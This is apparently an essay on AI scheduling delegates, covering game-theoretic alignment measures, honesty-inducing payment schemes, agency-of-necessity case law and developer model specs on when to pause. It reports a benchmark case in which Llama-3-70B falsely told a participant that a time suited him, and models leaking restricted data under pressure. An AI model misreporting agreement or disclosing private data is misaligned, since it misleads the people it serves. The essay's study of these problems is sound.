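| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group | How far the agents improve on the worst result of acting selfishly |

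Sourbut and colleagues measure a delegate's alignment with its user by rescaling both sets of preferences to the same size and taking the distance between them. The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. An agent's individual capability is 1 if it always makes its best response, and falls towards 0 as its responses get worse.

Collective capability, CC, depends on the average payoff. Let w* be the highest average the agents could reach, and w₀ the average in the worst equilibrium, which is an outcome that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own action. If the agents make no individual mistakes and reach an average of w, then

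CC = (w − w₀) / (w* − w₀)

For Ana and Dan, w₀ is 2 and w* is 6. Their delegates score 0 if both wait and 1 if both send lists.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best possible one. Leaving out some constants, it has the form

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r · [individual mistakes + (1 − CC) · (w* − w₀)] + R

The misalignment term sums the differences between each agent and its principal, weighting them more heavily where the principal has strong preferences. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. In the example, the delegates are perfectly aligned and make no mistakes, with r = 1 and R = 0. The limit is therefore (1 − 0) × (6 − 2) = 4, which equals Ana and Dan's average loss.

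Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, the principals can lose almost the entire difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. In another family of games, the loss still approaches the maximum as the agents' preferences become almost identical.

The remainder R matters in deciding how much weight Dan should get, which the delegates' perfect obedience does not determine. Suppose Ana's delegate rates her times from 0 to 10 and Dan's rates his from 0 to 100. Both represent their users' preferences perfectly, but if they choose the time with the highest combined rating, they will nearly always favour Dan. R disappears when every delegate's units convert into its user's at the same rate. Otherwise, perfectly aligned and capable delegates reach a result that nobody can improve on without hurting someone, but it may not have the highest average.

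In simulations of small random games, Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did. This result may not apply to calendar scheduling, partly because coordinating is easy in such small games. The model also has no step in which an agent consults its principal, so waiting can only be represented in the payoffs, as in the table for Ana and Dan.

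### Three views of other people's time

Ana's delegate could count Dan's time exactly as it counts hers. The argument for this has three premises. Losing an hour is as bad for Dan as for Ana, other things being equal. Anyone whose choice causes a loss should take the whole loss into account, whoever bears it. A delegate has no family or plans of its own that might justify favouring one person. If these hold, the delegate should do whatever is best for everyone affected, which means setting β, the weight on others' time, at 1. Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare this way, by averaging everyone's payoffs, though they say their concepts don't depend heavily on that choice.

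The deadlock ends when delegates count both users' payoffs equally. Each delegate then sends a list whatever the other does, because the combined payoff is 12 instead of 9 in one case and 9 instead of 4 in the other. Any β above 0.4 would be enough.

If only Ana's delegate is impartial, it sends a list while Dan's waits. She gets 1 and he gets 8, because both delegates are looking after Dan but only hers is looking after her. Few people would keep a delegate like Ana's for long. It could be impartial only towards delegates that are also impartial, but it would need some way to check which ones are.

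Impartial delegates can still leave one user worse off than delegates that each serve only their own user. Sourbut and colleagues give an example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. If both take the motorway, each passenger gets 3. The highest average comes from sending one car along each road, which gives one passenger 6 and the other 2. The second passenger would have done better if each car had served only its own passenger, because both cars would then have taken the motorway.

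On a less demanding view, the delegate may favour Ana within fixed limits of courtesy. People may normally put their own plans ahead of a stranger's, and Ana may delegate anything she may do herself. But she may not keep people waiting indefinitely or invent excuses, so neither may her delegate. A rule such as "send a list of times within one working day" would follow from this. If both delegates keep to it, they avoid the deadlock, and nobody has to work out what an hour of Dan's time is worth.

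But fixed limits don't vary with how much is at stake. If a delegate may keep people waiting for ten minutes, one colleague loses ten minutes, but thirty people lose five hours between them. A limit strict enough for the thirty would stop the delegate from consulting Ana even when only a patient friend is waiting. Software also makes it easy to use the full limit every time. Someone who writes her own reminders will seldom send as many as courtesy allows, but a delegate can send that many to each of two hundred people. Designers could add rules for large groups and frequent requests, but each added rule makes the limit more like a price.

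The third possibility is to have the delegate serve only Ana and to charge her for the time that other people lose. This assumes that Ana is the best judge of how much a decision matters to her, and that she will weigh other people's losses properly if she has to pay for them. The delegate then doesn't need to judge what is fair, because serving Ana includes keeping her charges low. In the example, any charge above 2 for waiting makes sending a list the better choice, whatever the other delegate does.

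A charge deters people only as much as it hurts them, so a charge in money deters the rich least. Someone who has paid for being late may also feel entitled to be late instead of sorry for it. The people who waited get nothing for their lost time unless the payment goes to them. These problems are serious, but they depend on how the charge works, and researchers have designed several schemes for scheduling.

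### Paying for honest answers

Any such scheme relies on what people report about their own time, and they can gain by lying. Dan may claim to be busy at four when he would just rather meet at nine.

A well-known remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others. Suppose Ana prefers Monday to Tuesday by 8 units, while Ben and Chloe prefer Tuesday by 3 and 2. Monday wins by 8 to 5, and Ana pays the 5 that Ben and Chloe lose. If she had preferred Monday by only 4, she could still have won by claiming 8, but she would have paid 5 for a gain of 4. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook that also uses a meeting scheduler as an example, calls a scheme truthful in this strong sense if nobody can ever do better by misreporting.

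Availability is harder to handle than preferences. In *Mechanism design for multi-agent meeting scheduling*, Crawford and Veloso (2004) looked for schemes in which honesty is in each person's interest and nobody is worse off for taking part. They show that no scheme can do both if people declare their own availability and their preferences can take any form. Roughly, this is because people can claim to be busy at times they merely dislike unless there is a penalty for doing so, and a penalty may leave people who really are busy worse off than if they had stayed out.

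Crawford and Veloso suggest two partial remedies. Asking people how much they value each other's presence makes it less likely that somebody loses by taking part. Asking for their preferences over whole schedules, not just single meetings, reduces the incentive to lie, though people presumably have to reveal more.

*A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2021) uses "convenience points" in place of money. Suppose Dan's delegate offers three slots to Ana's delegate, which scores each from 0 (impossible) to 3 (perfectly satisfactory). Ana spends no points on a score of 3, one on a 2 and two on a 1. If her delegate scores nine o'clock 3, one o'clock 2 and four o'clock 1, she spends three points. Dan receives them if he chooses one of the slots, but he must compensate her if she dislikes the one he chooses.

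The scheme sets the compensation so that Ana can expect to get back the points she spends. If she thinks Dan is equally likely to choose each slot, payments of 0, 3 and 6 points would achieve this. Dan would then gain 3 points by choosing nine o'clock, break even at one o'clock and lose 3 points at four o'clock. Since he needs points to get his way in later meetings, he has a selfish reason to consider what suits Ana.

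The scheme does not charge anyone for giving a slot a score of 0, which marks them as busy. If Ana lies about being busy, she loses the chance of compensation for that slot, but the main deterrent is the risk that the meeting never happens. Dan's delegate can't go back to slots it offered in an earlier round, and Farhadi and Jennings assume that everyone regards a failure to agree as infinitely bad. They prove that, under these conditions, participants do best to follow the rules honestly. The assumption suits a team that has to meet, but not a job candidate who would happily skip the interview. He can refuse every slot without being charged, and he probably should be able to.

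*A contract-based incentive mechanism for distributed meeting scheduling* (Di and Jennings, 2021) instead rewards people for being available. An invitee answers "free", "OK" or "busy", and the host gives credits for the first two answers but not for "busy". The reward must be large enough that people who can attend say so, but small enough that people who can't attend don't claim they can. Suppose an awkward slot would cause Ana 2 units of inconvenience if she can attend and 10 if she is really busy, and a false answer is worth 1 unit to her because it hides private information. The reward for "OK" must then be more than 2 + 1 = 3 and less than 10 − 1 = 9.

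Di and Jennings also require a valid reason for being busy, such as "another meeting" rather than "not available". A host who rejects the reason can either insist that the person attend or go ahead without them. This makes lying harder but also forces honest people to explain themselves. In simulations, their scheme leaked 58% less private information than ordinary calendar sharing and achieved over 88% of the benefit of the best central schedule. Neither pair of researchers reports testing their scheme on people, who might resent having to justify a private appointment more than Di and Jennings assumed in their simulations.

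How much privacy someone loses depends on who is asking. A doctoral student, for instance, may want her supervisor to think she is nearly always free. Farhadi and Jennings measure the gap between what the other person believes and what the user would like them to believe. If the student's supervisor thinks there is a 60% chance that she is free on Thursday, and she would like it to be 100%, the gap is 0.4. Admitting that she is busy widens the gap to 1, a privacy loss of 0.6. Saying that she is free closes it, a gain of 0.4.

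Zou and colleagues used the convenience-point scheme for CalBench's two DSM protocols, and the more private protocol did much worse. A much earlier paper, *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* by Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, describes a related trade-off among three schedulers that nobody can profitably deceive. The simplest gives users no privacy, and the more complex ones protect privacy better but need each user to enter more information.

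### Charging for the wait

These payments encourage people to be honest about when they can meet, but they don't charge a slow user for keeping others waiting. Farhadi and Jennings subtract a penalty for each round of bargaining, and *Negotiation in Semi-cooperative Agreement Problems* (Crawford and Veloso, 2008) treats an agreement as worth less the longer it takes. In both models, though, each side considers only its own loss from the delay. *Are you Going to Do That?* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2015) comes closer, with payments that depend on what people do after settling on a time, such as whether they turn up.

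A charge for waiting would change which questions Ana wants her delegate to ask. Take the meeting room's figures again (a five-minute average reply and 1 unit a minute for each person waiting), and add 2 units for interrupting her. If she has to pay for the others' loss, her net gain from answering four different questions is as follows:

| Question | Gain if Ana decides | People waiting | Net gain without the charge | Net gain with the charge |
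|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the team meeting start without her? | 20 | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| Should a small call start without her? | 20 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Which of two rooms should a visitor go to? | 4 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Which day suits her next month? | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the charge, Ana wants her delegate to ask her about all four decisions. With it, she wants the delegate to ask only about the small call and next month's meeting, and would rather let it make the other two decisions.

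A delegate with β set at 1 would ask the same two questions, but the charge also gives Ana a reason to answer faster. While three people wait for the call, every minute she saves reduces her charge by 3 units. A delegate that counted their time without charging her for it would still ask, but she would gain nothing by hurrying. If she could cut her average reply time to under three minutes, she would want to decide about the team meeting too. She could also avoid the question by telling her delegate beforehand what to do if she is late.

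The same charge might not change her chief executive's habits. If each unit matters only a tenth as much to him, a charge of 30 affects him as a charge of 3 would affect her, and he will still want to be asked all four questions. Points could prevent this if everyone received the same number, but a company might well give its managers more. Giving the points to the people who waited would compensate them, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate what their time is worth.

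### One scheduler for everyone

Ana and Dan could also share a single scheduler instead of using separate delegates. It would ask both of them for times and choose one. It would have no other delegate to wait for, but somebody would still have to decide how much each person's interests count. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' interests, within rules about authority and access to information. In the paper's meeting test, everyone has equal weight, and the time must suit everyone whose attendance is required.

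The test has 216 scenarios, with a language model playing the participants. In half of them, participants give their availability at the start, and in the other half the scheduler has to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3, the best of 26 models, found a valid time in 80.1% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 found one in 69.4%. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of the scenarios where it had everyone's availability at the start and 75.0% of those where it had to ask. Larger groups made success less likely and took more turns.

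Keeping track of separate people seems to be the main difficulty. Yang and colleagues reran the test on four models but let one organiser answer for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. This is strong evidence because the calendars had not changed.

A delegate that schedules for a group can fail the person whose schedule doesn't fit the group's. In one case, a participant called Rupert said he could meet on Wednesday only at eleven or two because of critical maintenance work. Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on half past ten and told him that the time worked for him too. Ana's own delegate might also have misread her calendar, but it would not have had to keep her answers separate from five other people's.

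A shared scheduler may also favour senior people without being told to. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models conflicting instructions from several users and told them whose had priority. When the person with the most junior job title had the highest authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, although the models had been told that titles did not matter. The other three models showed no clear change. The researchers warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities, and recommend letting users contest decisions.

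Sharing a scheduler also puts everyone's information in one place. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could keep a restricted resource from unauthorised users, some of whom lied or applied pressure. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9, but gave authorised users what they were entitled to only 60.4% of the time. A scheduler that failed in the same ways might reveal Ana's appointments to Dan, or withhold the free times he needs.

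These results don't show whether sharing a scheduler would save people time. Like CalBench, the test doesn't measure how long people wait, and Yang and colleagues did not run the same meetings with separate delegates. If Ana is late and out of reach, a shared scheduler still has to wait, guess or postpone, just as her own delegate would.

A shared scheduler makes the most sense within a team, where people can agree on the weights and complain if those weights work badly. A recruiter and a candidate have no such arrangement. If the recruiter's company runs the scheduler, the candidate can't tell how much weight it gives his time, so he has good reason to send his own delegate.

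## Written rules for a delegate that cannot reach its user

A shared scheduler and a private delegate are equally stuck when the person they need to ask doesn't reply. Railway companies had the same problem when owners failed to collect their goods, and English judges decided when a company could act without the owner's permission and who had to pay if it did. AI developers have recently written their own rules about when a model should stop and ask.

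### A horse, some tomatoes and a stock of furs

Lawyers call the judges' rule agency of necessity. It allows someone to act for an owner without permission and at the owner's expense. A business-law textbook from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions. The owner must have entrusted the person with property, and there must be a commercial need for the action or expense. Contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult. The person must also act in good faith and in the owner's interest.

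The textbook's example is *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874). Swaffield sent a horse by rail to Sandy station. It arrived late at night with nobody to meet it, so the railway company put it in a livery stable. Swaffield refused to give any instructions unless the company took full responsibility for storing and delivering the horse. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable charges, and the court made him pay.

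The third condition fits this case badly, because the company could reach Swaffield but couldn't get a usable instruction from him. The House of Lords addressed this a century later in *The Winson* (1981). Salvors had paid to store a cargo of wheat, and the owner knew but gave no instructions. Lord Diplock distinguished recovering the cost of looking after someone's goods from committing the owner to a contract with somebody else. Only the second requires that the agent could not reach the owner.

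In Springer v Great Western Railway (1921), one of the cases in LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, the company was carrying tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. Bad weather held up the ship for three days, and a strike then delayed unloading at Weymouth. The tomatoes were going bad, so the company sold them locally. Selling them may well have been the best option, but the court ordered the company to pay the owner damages because it could have asked him first and hadn't.

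In a third case, Prager v Blatspiel (1924), the agents really couldn't reach the owner. Fur dealers in London were holding furs for a buyer in Romania when the First World War cut him off. They sold the furs, and after the war he demanded them. According to LawTeacher, the dealers lost because the furs were rising in value, the buyer was willing to wait, and the dealers had not acted in good faith.

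An agent therefore needs both an urgent decision and an owner it cannot contact. The railway company lost because it could have contacted the owner of the tomatoes, and the fur dealers lost because their decision was not urgent. A delegate that acts alone whenever its user is silent would repeat the dealers' mistake if the question could wait. The early Electric Elves agents, which took over after five minutes without a reply, would also have struggled to show that their users were extraordinarily difficult to contact.

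This doctrine would do little for the six colleagues in the meeting room, because it mainly protects the principal's property, not other people's time. The horse, the tomatoes and the furs all belonged to the person the agent claimed to act for. If the user's delegate lets her colleagues start without her, it saves their time and may go against her interest. She arguably has an interest in keeping their goodwill, but annoying them for twenty minutes is far less serious than letting a horse starve.

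Judges could extend the doctrine. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, quotes Mr Justice McCardie's remark in the furs case that the common law "must grow with the development of the nation". But better communications make the third condition harder to meet. An agent with a telephone can seldom claim that it had no way to ask, and a delegate can message its user in several ways at once. The open question is how long the delegate must keep trying when its user doesn't answer her phone.

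### Promises the user never approved

Many of a delegate's actions need no emergency rule. A secretary can tell visitors that her employer is running late, because anyone who hires a secretary expects that. A user who hands over her calendar probably expects the same of her delegate. Problems arise when the delegate promises more than the user allowed.

Suppose a delegate orders lunch for seven from the same caterer every week, at £12 a head, and its user always pays. One week it orders for thirty without asking her, but the caterer has good reason to think she approved. Lawyers call this apparent authority. According to legalguide.ie's *Types of Agency*, a principal has to honour a deal if she led the other party to believe, even by implication, that the agent had authority, and the other party relied on it. Here the user would owe £360 instead of £84.

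The impression has to come from the user or someone she has authorised. A delegate can't create it by telling a new caterer that it speaks for her, though a message from her own e-mail address might be enough. The caterer can then enforce the order against her, but she can't enforce it against the caterer unless she ratifies it, meaning she approves it afterwards.

Ratification lets a user who was out of reach answer late. Her delegate can take a provisional step, report it, and let her adopt it when she lands. This works if the other party knows that the arrangement is provisional and can easily undo it. It doesn't work for something that can't be undone, such as an order of thirty lunches that people have already eaten.

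If the user did nothing to suggest that her delegate had authority, the caterer bears the loss at first. The caterer could recover it from a human agent, because since *Collen v Wright* (1857) English courts have made people who claim authority they lack compensate those who relied on the claim. A principal who has to honour an unauthorised deal can also claim against a human agent who disobeyed instructions. But a delegate has no money, so the loss stays with the user or the caterer unless one of them can recover it from the company that supplied the software.

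Courts and legislators have mostly treated software as the responsibility of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, not agency, and an airline has more control over its chatbot than a private user has over a delegate. Still, a user who blamed her delegate for a false promise would probably get little sympathy.

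In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion an agent should have and to whom it owes loyalty. Kolt is less confident about the usual remedies of rewards, monitoring and penalties, which may work poorly on agents that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret. A human agent who might have to pay for a false promise has a reason to hesitate before making it, but a delegate has that reason only if its developer builds it in.

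Even a perfect system of compensation for broken promises would give the six colleagues nothing, because they haven't bought anything from the user and hardly anyone would sue over twenty minutes in a meeting room.

### When Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft want a model to stop

Developers can write rules for losses too small to take to court. Several now publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them and identifies eight open problems.

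Anthropic released the current constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The company uses the document directly in training and relies more on principles than on rigid rules, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

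The third document, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, is still a draft, released for public consultation on 14 September. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that it covers the company's in-house MAI models, so it would apply to a delegate in Outlook only if one of those models ran it. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027.

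Anthropic most directly addresses the delay that pausing causes. In its constitution, it accepts that stopping for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this. For example, Claude can find a way to ask a person, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working on other things in the meantime. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The approach resembles the Electric Elves' later planner, which postponed a meeting while its question to the user was still unanswered.

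OpenAI also expects its models to do some things without asking. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) recommends clarifying questions where an action depends on what the user meant. For long autonomous tasks, it also calls for the user and the model to agree beforehand on the acceptable side effects, including time spent, and on when the model must pause. That would suit a user who is often out of reach, because she could decide before she boards the plane.

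Both companies prefer steps that the user can reverse, but it isn't always obvious which those are. OpenAI lists sending an e-mail among the actions that may be difficult or impossible to undo, and asks for extra care with it. In the meeting room, every useful step except waiting involves a message to the six. A message that the meeting will start at 10:15 can't be unsent, but a second message can correct it with little disruption. If the delegate cancels the meeting instead, three people may have left the building by the time it sends a correction. A model that judged only the type of action would treat the two messages alike.

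In the 2025 version, OpenAI's rule on side effects was a root rule, which neither users nor developers could override. It is now a default that a user can explicitly set aside, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. It could still matter to the people who bear the side effects, since the user can now waive a precaution that partly protects them. OpenAI's rules against serious harm remain, but they are unlikely to cover something as minor as a wasted half-hour.

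### Honest to everyone, loyal to one

Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. A delegate following this would not tell the six that the user is in a taxi when it does not know where she is. It could also warn them of a delay before they all sit down. But a delegate can be considerate and still keep them waiting.

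OpenAI's updated Model Spec lists care among its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and following social and professional norms. An office norm could be quite useful to a delegate. If everyone in a department starts meetings without latecomers after ten minutes, the delegate can do the same without estimating what anyone's time is worth. But a norm can be unfair if people start promptly without a junior colleague and wait half an hour for a director.

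Under both companies' rules, the six can't give the delegate orders. OpenAI gives no authority to text that a model reads through a tool, such as an incoming e-mail, unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it. Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions from people who aren't its principals as information. If a colleague writes "please just let us start", the delegate may take the request into account but doesn't have to follow it.

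This is a sensible defence against strangers who might e-mail a delegate and tell it to clear its user's calendar. But it also means that the people who can best judge the harm from the delay can't end it. The delegate should at least use what they tell it. If someone writes that they have to leave at half past ten, the delegate can treat that as evidence of how much harm the delay is doing and act on it, while still obeying only its user.

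### Failing a task and telling people about it

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI would all rather have a model fail than exceed its authority. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. Anthropic tells Claude that it may report that it can't see how to do a task as specified, and that doing so is much better than subverting a safeguard. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI preferred a clearly reported failure to a risky action that the user would be unlikely to approve. According to Mowshowitz, the new version of the Spec adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by acting indirectly or through another agent.

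Outsiders have good reason to want this, because a delegate that oversteps may cancel their meetings or promise them things that its user won't honour.

But in the meeting room example, failing can also harm outsiders. A delegate that can't reach its user and isn't allowed to postpone the meeting might log a failed task and stop. This keeps it within its authority but leaves the six people waiting. If it also tells them that it can't reach her or move the meeting, they can decide whether to start. A rule that favors failure should therefore require the delegate to tell the people who are waiting as well as its user, who may not see the report for hours.

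That message does disclose that the user isn't answering, though her colleagues could mostly work this out from her absence. A client or a job applicant might learn more from it than she would like, so the delegate could tell them only that it has no confirmed time yet.

### The six colleagues under each text

Suppose it is ten o'clock and the user has left no instructions for what to do if she's late. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should message her, tell the six truthfully that it hasn't heard from her, and probably move the start to 10:15 if its permissions allow. Meanwhile, it can keep checking her location.

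At 10:15 the user still hasn't replied. Claude can postpone again or tell the others to begin without her. Anthropic's guidance lists considerations for weighing possible harms, including how severe and reversible they are and how many people they affect, so six people waiting should count for more than one. But it doesn't set β, the weight on other people's time compared with the user's, so two copies of Claude could follow the guidance faithfully and make opposite choices.

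How much this matters depends on how quickly she is likely to reply. With the earlier figures for the meeting room, if she usually takes an hour, the delegate should stop waiting unless β is below about 0.06. Anthropic could settle this case by writing that other people's time counts for at least a tenth as much as the user's. If she usually replies in five minutes, the threshold is two-thirds, as before, and the delegate can't work out from a vague instruction to be considerate whether β is above or below it.

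In the new version of its text, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is mainly about users who are present and can reflect on a choice, such as whether to send an angry e-mail. If it applied to an absent user, the delegate could not tell the six that she has agreed to let them start, but it could still say that it expects her to agree. It is less clear whether the delegate may act on that expectation, because OpenAI's March explanation encourages agents to fill in missing details. Neither passage gives a time after which her silence should change the answer.

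The 2025 version required models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A late start doesn't involve any root rules, so this default wouldn't apply to the six.

Microsoft's ranking is clearest when the user has already forbidden something. If she told her delegate never to start without her, it must not invent a reason to do so. Her instruction then works like the fixed rules that Friday's users could set, which applied even if colleagues had to wait. If she left no instruction, ranking human control first doesn't settle much, because letting the six people who are waiting decide whether to begin would also keep humans in control, although the delegate doesn't work for them. Microsoft could remove the ambiguity in its revision by adding that a model without permission to act should hand the choice to the people who are waiting, unless the user has ruled that out.

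A serious emergency would be easier for all three companies. If one of the six collapsed and the delegate could call for help, nobody would want it to wait for the user's approval. As with the ranked rules for disaster-response teams, the hard part is deciding whether an ordinary delay counts as harm at all.

The user can avoid most of these problems by telling the delegate in advance what to do. An instruction such as "if I'm ten minutes late and you can't reach me, start without me" gives the delegate clear authority, and she can still make an exception for a meeting that matters to her. She could also write "wait for me, however long it takes". Both instructions are valid, since the delegate works for her, but the six people waiting may only find out which one she chose when she is late.
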